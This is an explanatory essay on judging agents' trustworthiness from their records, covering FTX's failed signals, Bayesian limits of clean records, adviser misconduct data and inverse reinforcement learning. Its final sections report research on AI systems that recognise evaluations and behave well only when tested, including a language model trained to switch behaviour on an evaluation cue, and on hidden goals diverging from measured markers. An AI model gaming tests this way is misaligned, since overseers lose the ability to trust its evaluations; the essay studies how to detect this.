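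In two experiments, participants were more likely to help without calculating when others could see how they decided. In the trust game, senders trusted uncalculating helpers more than calculating ones, and these helpers did behave more trustworthily.

The separating condition helps to explain why. Someone who will help anyway loses little by not looking at the cost, while someone who wants to help only when it is cheap risks paying a high price he could have avoided by looking. But such experiments involve small sums. When the trust to be won is worth far more than the favour, an opportunist can do the favour without looking and still come out ahead. The participants also behaved differently when observed, so some of them probably avoided looking for show.

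### The signals that failed at FTX

FTX, co-founded by Sam Bankman-Fried, was once the world's second-largest cryptocurrency exchange, where customers deposited money to trade digital currencies. It collapsed in November 2022. A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy a year later, and a judge sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Customers lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to the Associated Press's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried’s fraud conviction* (2026).

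A federal appeals court unanimously upheld Sam Bankman-Fried's conviction on 12 June 2026. He could still ask the full appeals court or the Supreme Court to take the case, and he has also asked President Trump for a pardon. Protos' *Sam Bankman-Fried needs favor from Trump after failed appeal* reports that the White House has publicly declined. The conviction still stood in August, when ABC News published *Sam Bankman-Fried's appeal denied by federal court* (2026).

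The appeals court found that he had assured customers, investors and regulators that customer funds were safe while spending them on property, political contributions and investments. Much of the money went to Alameda Research, a hedge fund he controlled. He argued that the investments were sound and that customers would eventually have got their money back. The court held that he had defrauded customers as soon as he moved their money, whatever he believed about returning it. Like some of Cressey's embezzlers, he may have thought of taking the money as borrowing.

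Sam Bankman-Fried could give assurances about his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, without spending anything. FTX also advertised during the Super Bowl and had endorsements from the quarterback Tom Brady, the basketball player Stephen Curry and the comedian Larry David. The advertising and endorsements were expensive, but an honest exchange would have paid about as much for them. They were evidence that FTX had money, but not that the money was its own. Since the fraud could stay hidden for years, even a very large advertising budget could be worthwhile for a dishonest exchange.

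Sam Bankman-Fried improved his reputation with lavish gifts to charities and politicians, according to The Spokesman-Review's *Sam Bankman-Fried loses bid to overturn crypto fraud conviction*. The court found that he had paid for political contributions with his customers' money. An honest donor would have used his own, so the signal cost the opportunist less than it would have cost a loyal agent. That made the donations worse than useless as a signal, because a signal separates the two only if it costs the opportunist more. Bankman-Fried also promised to give away nearly all his fortune, but this would cost him nothing until he kept the promise.

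Sam Bankman-Fried's modest appearance was also easy to fake. Caroline Ellison, who had run Alameda, testified at his trial that he swapped a luxury company car for a Toyota Corolla because he thought it was better for his image.

The criminal penalty for lying to Congress deters only people who expect to be caught, so testifying there may be a weaker signal of trustworthiness than it looks. At the sentencing, Judge Lewis Kaplan said that Bankman-Fried "made a very bad bet about the likelihood of getting caught".

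Investors could also be reassured by each other's investments. Sequoia Capital, one of the best-known venture capital firms, had to write off more than $200 million it had put into FTX. An investor who put money into FTX because Sequoia had done so was relying on Sequoia's checks, so ten such investors added no evidence that FTX could be trusted.

Investors with enough money at stake to insist on better evidence could have asked for the minutes of board meetings. John Ray, who took over the group in bankruptcy, reported that many of its companies had never held a board meeting. Investors could also have asked to see Alameda's accounts and every transfer between it and FTX. Because Bankman-Fried falsified records, they would have needed confirmation directly from the banks as well. The name of an auditor was not enough evidence. In 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission charged FTX's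 auditor, Prager Metis, with negligence in its FTX audits, and the firm settled the case.

In a 2022 complaint, the Commission alleged that FTX had some customers send deposits to an account in the name of North Dimension, a company that Alameda controlled. Those customers could see the name on their payment slips. An unfamiliar account name doesn't prove fraud, but it is a good reason to ask who owns the account.

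Customers could also test FTX by withdrawing money, and for years those withdrawals went through. A small withdrawal was a poor test, because a dishonest exchange can easily afford to pay it and has a strong incentive to do so. In November 2022, the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth was in a digital token that FTX had created. Customers then tried to withdraw billions of dollars within days, and FTX couldn't pay them.

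## How much does a clean record prove?

A clean record is good evidence of loyalty only if an opportunist would probably not have produced the same record. Landlords, lenders and employers often judge people by their records, assuming that someone who has behaved well so far will go on doing so. Anyone who judged FTX this way had reason to trust it, because the exchange had paid its customers' withdrawals for years before it collapsed.

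### Easy tests and hard tests

Every chance an agent has to betray the principal is a kind of test. The agent passes if the principal finds no betrayal, either because there was none or because the agent hid it. Suppose that out of 1,000 advisers, 800 are loyal and pass every test, and 200 are opportunists.

Most tests are easy for an opportunist to pass, because he has little reason to fail them. If he passes each easy test with a probability of 0.99, his chance of passing 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. After 100 easy tests, all 800 loyal advisers have a clean record, but so do 73 of the opportunists. The chance that an adviser with a clean record is an opportunist is therefore 73 in 873, or 8.4 per cent.

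Now suppose the advisers instead face a single hard test, which an opportunist passes with probability 0.3. This leaves 60 opportunists among the 860 advisers who pass, or 7 per cent. The one hard test is better evidence than 100 easy ones, and about 120 easy tests would match it.

Statisticians call this kind of calculation *Bayesian updating*. If *b* is the base rate of opportunists and *q* is an opportunist's chance of passing each test, then after *n* passes the chance that the agent is an opportunist is

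*bqⁿ* / (*bqⁿ* + 1 − *b*)

The likelihood ratio is 1/*qⁿ*, since a loyal agent is certain to pass.

| Tests passed | Opportunists with a clean record, out of 200 | Likelihood ratio | Chance that the adviser is an opportunist |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 1 | 20% |
| 100 easy tests | 73 | 2.7 | 8.4% |
| 1 hard test | 60 | 3.3 | 7.0% |
| 2 hard tests | 18 | 11 | 2.2% |
| Any number, if opportunists recognise and pass them all | 200 | 1 | 20% |

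The figure for two hard tests depends on the assumption that an opportunist who passes the first is no more likely than other opportunists to pass the second. That is optimistic, since a patient or cautious opportunist may well pass both.

An ordinary year is an easy test for the teacher's adviser. He would lose more by betraying her than the $3,000 he would gain, so ten clean years mostly show that his incentives were good. If she forgot about an account with $50,000 in it and only he knew, that would be a hard test, but she would find out about it only if he passed by reminding her.

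The last row of the table applies to a restaurant owner who knows the health inspector by sight, or to an AI system that can recognise a test. A principal often doesn't know whether her agent has this ability. Suppose that half of the opportunists recognise every test, and the others pass each easy test with probability 0.99. After 100 clean tests, the chance that the adviser is an opportunist is still 15 per cent, and no number of further tests would bring it below 11 per cent.

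Loyal agents also make mistakes, which weakens the evidence further. If a loyal adviser fails one easy test in 200 by accident, 100 passes lower the chance that the adviser is an opportunist only from 20 to 13 per cent, while a single failure raises it from 20 to 33 per cent. One failure can therefore change the estimate more than 100 passes, even though most advisers who fail once are loyal.

### The rule of three

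A principal who doesn't know how opportunists behave or how common they are can still use a clean record to put an upper limit on how often her agent fails. If he fails with probability *p* on each of *n* independent occasions, the chance of a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the highest failure rate that would still produce a clean record at least one time in 20. The natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, and for small *p* the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is about −*p*, so *p* is roughly 3/*n*.

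By the *rule of three*, if an adviser has made 100 decisions without a betrayal, his client can be 95 per cent confident that the adviser's rate of betrayal is below about 3 per cent. This means that an adviser with a higher rate would have produced such a clean record less than 5 per cent of the time, not that there is a 95 per cent chance that he is loyal.

An upper limit of 3 per cent on the betrayal rate may not be very reassuring, since a rate that high would mean about three betrayals in the next 100 decisions. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. The trials must also be independent, and 100 trades made in one month under the same watchful supervisor are closer to a single trial than to 100.

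The rule also applies only to conditions like those in the sample. If the adviser never stood to gain more than $500 from any of the 100 decisions, they provide almost no evidence of what he would do for $20,000. Large temptations are rare, so the relevant sample is usually tiny. An adviser who has resisted three of them could still give in up to 63 per cent of the time, by the exact version of the same calculation.

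### Opportunists with good reputations

Opportunists can have clean records by luck, but they may also work hard to build them, because they can gain more from people who trust them. In Kreps and Wilson's chain-store model, an ordinary chain fights early competitors so that later ones will think it might enjoy price wars.

Suppose competitors nevertheless opened shops in the first 16 of the 20 towns, and the chain fought them all. The 17th competitor would still think there was a one in ten chance that the chain enjoyed fighting, as everyone did at the start, because both kinds of chain would have fought. He would stay out. By the 18th town, an ordinary chain has little left to protect and fights only a third of the time. A price war there is therefore better evidence than the 16 earlier ones, and raises the chance that the chain enjoys fighting from 10 to 25 per cent. Another in the 19th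 town raises it to 50 per cent.

Paul Milgrom and John Roberts explored many of the same issues in a companion article, with more detail about how firms work. The chain store imitates a tough competitor rather than a loyal agent, but the same reasoning applies to an opportunist who pretends to be loyal. His good conduct reveals little as long as he has a strong reason to keep pretending.

Sobel (1985), in *A Theory of Credibility*, applied this idea to trust between people who don't know each other's motives. Someone becomes credible by repeatedly giving accurate and valuable information, and may later find that he can gain by exploiting his reputation. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, describes an adviser whose interests are opposed to those of the person he advises. The adviser sometimes tells the truth to build his reputation and sometimes lies to exploit it.

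Suppose the teacher plans to sell her house in five years and have her adviser invest the proceeds. He could make $3,000 by betraying her now or $40,000 by betraying her then, but he can do it only once because she would leave. An opportunist who is patient enough will wait, so his clean record will be longest just before he betrays her.

British intelligence used an agent's good record to deceive the Germans in the Second World War. The Germans believed that Juan Pujol, a Spaniard in London, was running a network of spies for them, but he was working for the British. He sent enough true information to win their trust, and in June 1944 he told them that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais.

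The political scientist Axelrod (1979) studied when to use a means of surprise. Using one usually risks revealing it, so whoever has it must decide whether to use it now or save it for something more important. Axelrod concluded that leaders may be most overconfident about predicting an opponent just when the stakes get large. He also thought that better ways to observe an opponent might make deception easier, presumably because people who rely heavily on what they observe are easier to mislead.

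Bils, Judd and Smith (2024), who modelled the handling of secret intelligence sources, also say that exploitation usually comes after early trust-building. The same pattern can occur without a plan to deceive from the start. In Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), *Starting small to communicate*, a person with a hidden bias may act as if she had none while larger decisions lie ahead, because she would otherwise lose access to good information. Good conduct in small matters is therefore weak evidence of good conduct in large ones if the agent knows the large ones are coming.

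Experiments offer some evidence that people manage their credibility. *Fool Me Once* (Cooper, Hamman and Weber, 2020) studied a joint investment in which leaders knew more than their followers and often had more to gain. Leaders sometimes didn't recommend an investment that could have earned them money, so that followers would believe them on other occasions. This restraint helps the followers while it lasts, but it doesn't show that the leader cares about them.

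### Honest agents who protect their records

Loyal agents also want to be believed, and this can make their advice worse. Suppose the teacher is choosing between a fund that pays her adviser a commission and one that doesn't. Both are equally likely to be the better choice for her. A loyal adviser correctly judges which fund is better 80 per cent of the time and says what he thinks, while an opportunist always recommends the fund that pays him. She thinks her adviser is 80 per cent likely to be loyal.

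If he recommends the fund with the commission and it turns out to be worse, the chance that he is loyal falls to 44 per cent. Even if the fund turns out to be better, the chance falls to 76 per cent, because only an opportunist was certain to recommend it. A loyal adviser who thinks the fund with the commission is better for her may therefore recommend the other one, so that she will listen to him next year.

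Morris proved that if a good adviser cares enough about her reputation, her advice may become worthless. The listener learns nothing from her advice because he or she expects her to avoid anything that sounds biased, whatever she thinks. Concern for reputation also restrains bad advisers, and their early advice may still reveal who they are. Whether these benefits outweigh the loss of honest advice depends on the circumstances.

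A client who judges advisers only by how often they recommend products that pay them will penalise some loyal advisers and encourage others to hide their opinions. It is better to ask advisers for their reasons and check those reasons, particularly when the advice suits the adviser's own interests.

### How long a false reputation can last

An opportunist finds it harder to keep a good reputation if his clients see only his results and the results depend partly on luck. Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004), in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*, studied an agent who serves one client after another. He may always work hard, or he may be an opportunist who works hard only when it benefits him. Each client sees the earlier results but not how hard he worked. Cripps and colleagues proved that the clients will almost certainly discover an opportunist in the end, however patient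 he is.

In an earlier version of the paper, Cripps and colleagues (2003) explain why an agent who works hard only to protect his reputation can't do so forever. If he did, clients would expect equally good work from him and from a truly reliable agent, so a bad result would reveal nothing about his character. Bad results would then not harm his reputation, and he would have no reason to work hard. He must therefore slack off sometimes. Once clients have a long history to look at, one more bad result hardly changes their opinion, so each lapse does him little harm. Over time, however, the lapses add up and show clients which type of agent he is.

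The proof sets no limit on how long this takes. Suppose hard work produces a good quarter 80 per cent of the time and slacking off produces one 60 per cent of the time. A client starts out 80 per cent sure that her adviser is loyal. If he slacks off every quarter, she will need about six and a half years of results, on average, to become 80 per cent sure that he is an opportunist. If he slacks off in only one quarter out of ten, chosen at random, she will need more than 500 years. That is true even if she knows how often an opportunist slacks off, because she can't tell which quarters to look at.

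If clients can see exactly what a disloyal agent does, his false reputation can last forever, because a single lapse would expose him and he never risks one. His clients get the same service that a loyal agent would give them, but only while he has a reason to protect his reputation. Close observation may therefore improve an agent's conduct while making it harder to find out whether he is loyal.

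Agents also change, and Cripps and colleagues suggest that reputations can last if clients are never quite sure they are still dealing with the same type of agent. A restaurant might change hands, for example, and the new owner would have to win customers over again. This uncertainty also makes old records less useful, since twenty good years under the previous owner are weak evidence about the new one.

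### What a bad record shows

A bad record reveals more than a clean one, because loyal agents rarely have bad records, whereas any opportunist with enough patience can keep a clean one. *The Market for Financial Adviser Misconduct* (Egan, Matvos and Seru, 2016) measured how much a bad record reveals, using the public records of about 1.2 million people who worked as financial advisers in the United States between 2005 and 2015.

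American financial advisers have to disclose 23 kinds of event, and Egan and colleagues counted six of them as misconduct. These include criminal offences, regulatory penalties and customer complaints that ended in a settlement or an award. They didn't count personal bankruptcies or complaints that the customer withdrew or lost. About 7 per cent of advisers had a record of misconduct, and the median payment to a customer was $40,000.

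In a typical year, 0.6 per cent of advisers had a new case of misconduct. After a case, an adviser's chance of another was 11 per cent in the following year, about 4 per cent in the fifth year and 1.5 per cent in the ninth. Overall, past offenders were five times as likely to offend as the average adviser. The pattern held when Egan and colleagues compared advisers at the same firm in the same county and year.

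Some of the repeat cases may have been a single affair that led to complaints in different years, but this doesn't easily explain why the risk was still higher nine years later. Bad luck doesn't explain the repeats well either, because 27 per cent of the advisers with a record had more than one case, and chance alone would have produced about 2 per cent. In any given year, malpractice among American doctors is about as common as these cases are among advisers, but it affects more than half of doctors at some point, so a single case is weaker evidence about a doctor than about a financial adviser.

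A clean record is much less informative than a bad one. If the 7 per cent of advisers with a record of misconduct offend at five times the average rate of 0.6 per cent a year, or 3 per cent, the other 93 per cent must offend at about 0.4 per cent. A clean record therefore lowers an adviser's estimated risk from 0.6 to 0.4 per cent, while a bad one raises it to 3 per cent. Advisers with clean records are so numerous that they still account for about two-thirds of new misconduct, so a client who avoids everyone with a record reduces his risk by only about a third.

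These figures measure recorded misconduct, which is different from betrayal. A firm may settle a weak complaint because fighting it would cost more, and many betrayals never lead to a complaint. Customers and regulators may also watch past offenders more closely, which would make the offenders' records look somewhat worse by comparison.

Employers take misconduct seriously. Of the advisers with a new case, 48 per cent left their firm within a year, compared with 19 per cent of other advisers. But 44 per cent of those who left found another job in the industry within a year, not much below the 52 per cent for people who left without misconduct. About three-quarters of the offenders were therefore still working as advisers a year later.

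Advisers with misconduct records tended to join firms that paid less and already employed more people with records. Those firms were also less likely to dismiss anyone for new misconduct. At Oppenheimer & Co., almost one adviser in five had a record, while at USAA Financial Advisors it was about one in 36. An employer's record is therefore worth checking too. Misconduct was 40 per cent more common at firms where an owner or executive had a record.

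Offenders keep finding clients even though the disciplinary records are public. Egan and colleagues suggest that some clients don't know the records exist or how to interpret them. Misconduct was more common at firms that served ordinary savers, and in counties with older and less educated populations, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it.

Publishing records also works only if they are complete. American brokers can apply to have customer complaints removed from their public files. In *Deleting Misconduct* (2021), Colleen Honigsberg and Matthew Jacob found that brokers who had complaints removed were more likely than the average broker to commit new misconduct. If the teacher looks up her adviser and finds no complaints, it may be because they were removed.

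### Betrayals that benefit the person judging

People may know about a betrayal and still judge it too kindly, especially if they gained from it. In *Trustworthiness*, Merrie, Krems and colleagues ran six experiments in which 1,718 American adults imagined themselves in short stories. In one story, a friend could reveal another friend's secret to them. In another, they were having an affair with a married person. In a third, they were CIA officers trying to recruit a French official.

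Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they would trust the other person. The table shows the average ratings in the first three experiments.

| The other person | Betrayed nobody | Betrayed someone else in the participant's favour | Betrayed the participant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | 4.78 | 3.18 | 2.35 |
| Lover | 5.55 | 2.80 | 1.79 |
| French official | 4.27 | 2.96 | 2.26 |

People who had betrayed nobody always got the highest ratings. But participants trusted a betrayer more if the betrayal had helped them than if it had hurt them. That alone doesn't show that participants were biased, because someone who has already betrayed you may well be more likely to betray you in the future than someone who has betrayed a stranger.

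The next three experiments compared people who benefited from a betrayal with people who only read about one. Those who benefited were more trusting when the betrayer was a friend or a lover, but not when he was a diplomat. But people tend to trust their own friends and lovers more anyway, so Merrie and colleagues ran a seventh experiment with 383 people, in which everyone in the story was the participant's friend.

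A friend who kept the secret scored 4.56, one who told it to a third friend scored 3.00, and one who told it to the participant scored 4.06. The score therefore fell about two-thirds less when the participant was the one who heard the secret, although the friend had broken the same promise in both cases.

Merrie and colleagues don't regard this as a mistake. A friend who tells you someone else's secret may be showing that she values you more than the other person, and could therefore be less likely to betray you. They call this a conjecture because nobody has checked whether people who trust such betrayers benefit from it. The experiments also used imaginary people, and participants might judge real friends differently.

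The conjecture is more plausible for friends than for hired agents. Suppose a financial firm recruits an adviser who brings his former employer's confidential client list. The firm gains from this and may see it as a sign of commitment. But he probably took the list to help him get a better job, and he will have the same reason to take the firm's own list when another firm makes him an offer.

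## What can behaviour not reveal about an agent's goals?

A long, clean record rules out agents who would have betrayed somebody by now, but it doesn't distinguish between agents who would have produced the same record for different reasons.

Suppose the teacher is choosing between two advisers. Each has had 200 chances to earn a commission of up to $3,000 by recommending the wrong fund, and each has recommended the right one every time. One would turn down any commission, while the other turns down only those below $5,000, because small sums aren't worth the risk. The teacher can't tell from these records which adviser would take the $20,000 commission that a fund will offer next month.

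Until then, the two advisers are *observationally equivalent*, meaning that they behave identically in everything observed despite having different goals. Bayesian updating doesn't help the teacher, because every recommendation she has seen was equally probable from either man. The likelihood ratio is still 1 after 20,000 recommendations. More easy tests won't expose this opportunist, because he never fails them, though they would eventually expose one who sometimes did.

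The teacher would learn more from one offer of $6,000 than from thousands more below $5,000, because the larger offer would distinguish between these two advisers. It wouldn't distinguish the loyal adviser from one whose price is $50,000, because each refusal rules out only the advisers who would have accepted that offer.

### Many goals fit the same behaviour

Computer scientists face this problem when they try to infer someone's goal from their behaviour. In *inverse reinforcement learning*, a program observes an expert, such as a driver, and infers a *reward function*, which scores each action by how much the expert wants it. The expert's *policy* is what they do in each situation. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, found that the same policy is usually optimal for a large set of reward functions.

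The Gradient's *Learning from humans* gives an extreme example. If the reward is zero everywhere, every policy is equally good, so wanting nothing is consistent with any behaviour. Similarly, a van driver who takes the motorway every day, when it is faster than the back road and uses less fuel, may care about time, fuel or both. Some differences between reward functions don't matter. For example, doubling every reward leaves his choices unchanged. But whether he cares about time or fuel will matter when the faster route uses more fuel.

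Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward function that makes the observed policy better than the alternatives by the widest margin. This gives a program one answer to use, but the margin is not evidence that the agent really has that goal. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch repeat in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* that even perfect information about the best behaviour doesn't identify the reward. They offer a way to address this in "entropy-regularised" problems, where the agent benefits from varying its choices. How often it chooses each action can then also give information about the reward.

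Watching the driver on other roads would also help reveal his goal, as long as he always makes the best choice for it. Real agents make mistakes, which makes their goals harder to infer from what they do.

### Goals and mistakes

Suppose an adviser always recommends whichever fund pays him the most. At least four explanations fit:

| What he wants | How he chooses |
|---|---|
| Commissions | He picks the fund that serves his goal best |
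| His client's wealth | He wrongly believes that expensive funds perform better |
| Nothing | He recommends the best-paying fund out of habit, whatever he wants |
| To avoid commissions | He always picks the fund that serves his goal worst |

The last two are absurd, but his behaviour doesn't rule them out. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, use *planner* to mean the way an agent gets from a goal to its actions. They write *R* for the goal, *p* for the planner and π for the policy, so an explanation fits if *p*(*R*) = π.

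For any policy and any goal, some planner would produce that policy when given that goal. The proof takes one line, because a planner can produce the same policy whatever the goal is, like an adviser who acts out of habit.

More observation could distinguish the two advisers with clean records, because they would behave differently once one of them received a large enough offer. It would not help in the case Armstrong and Mindermann describe, where they assume the observer already knows what the agent would do in every situation and the goal is still undetermined.

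An observer could know enough about an adviser to predict every harmful recommendation he makes without knowing his goal. She would still need to know the goal to decide whether he had betrayed his client or made a mistake.

### Why the simplest explanation doesn't settle it

Scientists often choose between theories that fit the same data by preferring the simplest, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this rule doesn't eliminate the theory that the adviser hates commissions and always does the opposite of what he wants, though it seems likely to.

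They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Suppose the shortest program for the adviser's behaviour has 1,000 lines. Any explanation that combines a goal and a planner must also generate this behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter. But a program that runs the same 1,000 lines and gives him no goal is only slightly longer. The explanation that he wants nothing is therefore among the simplest available.

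The explanation of the adviser's behaviour that most people would accept is probably longer, because it has to specify his mistakes as well as his actions. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of a person's goals and errors would have to include the size of many such effects. If the account of the adviser took 1,200 lines, a rule that favoured short programs would reject it.

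An explanation that gives the adviser the opposite goal is also about as simple as the correct one. It reverses everything he wants and adds an instruction that he always acts to get the opposite of what he wants. The two changes cancel out, so his behaviour stays the same, and the explanation is hardly any longer when written as a program.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge weak points in the argument. The length of a program depends on the language, and someone could design a language in which the true explanation was a single character, so the results hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define. They also conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are more complex than absurd ones. In support, they point out that people disagree about which choices are rational, and that nobody has found a simple method for separating goals from errors.

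People judge each other's motives all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share some assumptions about what others want and how they reason, and argue that observation alone cannot supply these *normative assumptions*.

The study of Canadian financial advisers relied on the assumption that advisers want their own money to grow. Without it, the advisers' personal purchases would not suggest that they believed in the expensive funds they recommended. Hardly anyone would dispute this assumption, so relying on it does little harm in this case. Similar assumptions are riskier when the agent is an AI system, because its goals and errors may not resemble a person's.

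### An agent with a known goal

An observer who knows exactly what an agent wants may still be unable to predict what it will do in new conditions. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows this with an AI system that chooses between two treatments, A and B, and wants as many patients as possible to recover.

Bellot and colleagues assume that the system chooses whatever its internal model of the world predicts will work best. They also assume that the system is competent in the setting where people have observed it, meaning that its predictions about the effects of each treatment there match what happens. They call this *grounding*. This generous assumption makes prediction easier.

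The patients fall into five equally common types, which nobody can tell apart directly. Blood pressure has two levels, 0 and 1. A new group of patients will take another drug that fixes their blood pressure at level 1. The table shows which treatments work for each type in the observed data, and which would work at level 1 according to two possible internal models.

| Patient type | Observed blood pressure | Works in the observed data | Works at level 1, by Model 1 | Works at level 1, by Model 2 |
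|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | B | B | B |
| 2 | 0 | B | neither | A |
| 3 | 0 | A | B | A |
| 4 | 1 | both | both | both |
| 5 | 0 | neither | B | A |
| **Success of A** | | 40% | 20% | 80% |
| **Success of B** | | 60% | 80% | 40% |

Both models fit the observed data perfectly, and a system using either would choose B for the original patients. Once the drug fixes blood pressure at level 1, a system using Model 1 still chooses B, but a system using Model 2 switches to A. The models differ only on types 2, 3 and 5, because the data never include those patients at level 1.

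The paper's first theorem gives the exact condition under which an observer can rule out a choice without knowing which model the system uses. In this example, 40 per cent of patients were at level 1 and recovered with B. Nobody knows how B would work at level 1 for the 60 per cent who were at level 0, so its success rate with every patient at level 1 could be anywhere from 40 to 100 per cent. By the same reasoning, the range for A is 20 to 80 per cent. The ranges overlap, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

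For this example, the theorem reduces to a simple test. The observer can rule out A if

P(level 1 and recovery with B) + P(level 1 and no recovery with A) > 1

Here the sum is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. If the test fails, some model that fits all the data would lead the system to choose A, so no analysis of the same data could rule out that choice.

Prediction is easier if the new condition was already common in the data. Suppose 90 per cent of the observed patients had been at level 1, and B still worked for all of them and A for half. B's success rate could then be anywhere from 90 to 100 per cent and A's from 45 to 55 per cent, so a competent system would certainly choose B. With the same success rates at level 1, the observer can rule out A whenever more than two-thirds of the observed patients are at that level.

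Observing the system in several different settings can narrow the ranges further. But if the observer knows only that something affecting blood pressure has changed, and not how, she cannot rule anything out, however much data she has.

In this example, Model 1 and Model 2 differ in what the system believes, not in what it wants. Bellot and colleagues also consider a system with a hidden goal, such as its own idea of health instead of the medical marker its developers measure. Suppose that when the marker shows health, the system's own measure agrees at least 90 per cent of the time. In the original example, B could be at most 40 percentage points worse than A at level 1. The hidden goal raises that limit to 64 points. If nobody knows how the marker relates to the system's own measure, there is no useful limit.

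They also prove that behaviour can't show whether a system intends to be fair, meaning that it expects the same result for a patient as it would if the patient belonged to another group. The system's behaviour is always consistent with an intention to be fair, but never shows that its intentions are even close to fair.

So a loyal adviser may also surprise the teacher. An adviser who has managed savings well through ten years of low inflation may be wrong about high inflation, and neither the adviser nor the teacher will find out until inflation rises.

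### Agents that recognise a test

The two advisers with clean records differ only in how they respond to large offers. An agent can also respond to the test itself. *Evaluation awareness* is an AI system's ability to tell that it is being tested. A system with this ability could behave well in tests but differently in use.

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*, proves that good behaviour in tests then doesn't identify a single goal. It identifies only a class of agents that would all have passed. The proof makes three assumptions:

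- The evaluator observes the agent in a limited set of situations.
- The agent can make its behaviour depend on signs that somebody is testing it.
- At least two possible agents behave identically in all the observed situations and differently in some others.

No test limited to those situations can then tell the two agents apart. The third assumption already contains most of this conclusion, which would follow from it even without the second. Evaluation awareness matters because it makes the third assumption realistic, since a system that recognises tests can pass any number of them without changing what it does elsewhere.

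Santos-Grueiro illustrates this with a simulated agent that has to reach a goal without falling into lava. In the tests, every bridge had blue guardrails. In use, only half of them did. One agent always took the safe path, while another took it only when it saw guardrails, and otherwise took a risky shortcut. Over 100,000 runs in each setting, the results were:

| Agent | Failures in tests | Failures in use |
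|---|---|---|
| Always takes the safe path | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the safe path only with guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

Santos-Grueiro also trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B, to print one label when told in its instructions that it was being evaluated and another when told that it was in ordinary use. It did this perfectly with new questions. He uses this result to answer the objection to the theorem that training favours simple behaviour, so such a switch would be unlikely to develop. About 1,500 examples and ordinary training methods were enough to produce one. But he trained the model to have the switch, so the experiment shows that such models can exist but doesn't show that they develop by accident.

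The switch also stopped distinguishing evaluations from ordinary use when he reworded the announcements. The model printed the label for evaluations in 458 of 1,440 evaluations and in 501 of 1,440 cases of ordinary use. In most of the other cases it printed neither label. He takes this as further evidence that test results depend on superficial details. It also suggests that an evaluator could have exposed this particular switch by changing the wording.

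Santos-Grueiro doesn't call his claim a universal impossibility result, and it might not apply to a system too simple to respond to its context. He also doesn't argue that testing is useless or that an agent that passes is deceiving anyone. Tests can reveal failures and measure behaviour in the situations they cover, but a pass doesn't prove how the agent behaves in other situations.

### Motives and moral character in a game

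The theorems show that different goals can produce the same behaviour, but not how often this happens. Starace and Soule tried to measure how often in *Behavioral Inference at Scale* by creating agents whose supposed goals they already knew.

Starace and Soule had a language model, Llama 3.1-8B, play characters in a text adventure. Each character had one of four motives (wealth, safety, exploration or speed) and one of nine moral types from the game Dungeons & Dragons, which range from "lawful good" to "chaotic evil". The game calls these types "alignments", meaning a character's morals rather than how well an agent's goals match a principal's. Starace and Soule then trained other programs to identify the motive and moral type from records of play.

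The programs identified the motive in 98 to 100 per cent of cases, compared with 25 per cent for guessing. The best program identified the moral type in only 34 per cent of cases, compared with 11 per cent for guessing. On average, it recognised evil characters 43 per cent of the time and good ones 30.5 per cent.

Starace and Soule suggest that harmful acts are more distinctive than helpful ones. A character might help a stranger out of kindness, to follow a rule or to gain an ally, but fewer motives explain robbing him. Similarly, in the evidence on advisers' records, misconduct was more informative than its absence.

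However, the labels record what Starace and Soule told the model to play, not any goals the model had. In one example, a chaotic evil character was offered power over helpless prisoners and instead reported the abuse to the authorities. The scoring system gave this choice 0.9 out of 1 for staying in character. When a label fits the behaviour that badly, a program that fails to infer the label hasn't necessarily overlooked any evidence.

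Starace and Soule also kept only games that scored at least 0.7 for consistency, which probably made the characters easier to identify. Unlike an opportunist, the characters weren't trying to hide their morals. The model's safety training may also have affected how it played evil characters.

The results transferred poorly to characters played by three other language models. Without retraining, the programs identified 59 to 64 per cent of motives and 11 to 22 per cent of moral types. The experiment is therefore some evidence that an agent's goals are easier to identify than what it would refuse to do to achieve them. The exact percentages shouldn't be applied to other systems, and especially not to people.

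### How to narrow the possibilities

Behaviour is still useful evidence despite these results. An adviser who knowingly takes a commission at his client's expense rules out the hypothesis that he is loyal under every temptation. Good behaviour also rules out many hypotheses, including every one under which he would already have acted differently.

New observations are most useful when the remaining hypotheses predict different things. For the teacher's adviser, such observations might come from a falling market or a year when he is short of money. Bellot and colleagues' results support this, since a competent agent becomes more predictable when people have observed it in conditions like those it will face.

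Unannounced observation helps because an agent can treat tests differently only as far as it can recognise them. Santos-Grueiro proves a general version of this. Suppose a cue appears in 60 per cent of tests and 50 per cent of ordinary cases, and an agent betrays its principal only when the cue is absent. It betrays her in half of ordinary cases, but also in 40 per cent of tests, so its chance of passing ten independent tests is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6 per cent. If it couldn't tell tests from ordinary cases at all, it would have to behave the same way in both.

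Tests like this are hard to design when the temptation is large. If no tester would risk a real $20 million, an agent that can really take the money knows it isn't being tested.

Internal evidence can distinguish between agents that behave identically. Santos-Grueiro suggests examining an AI system's internal activity, because two systems may reach the same answers by different computations. For example, one system might check for signs of a test before answering, while the other doesn't. He doesn't claim that current tools can reliably detect such differences, and a researcher would still have to know which ones matter.

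The closest equivalent for a person or a firm is private correspondence. If one of the two advisers has written to a fund that he isn't interested in commissions below $5,000, the teacher could learn about his price from that message before the $20,000 offer arrives.

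## How well do tests predict what AI systems do in use?

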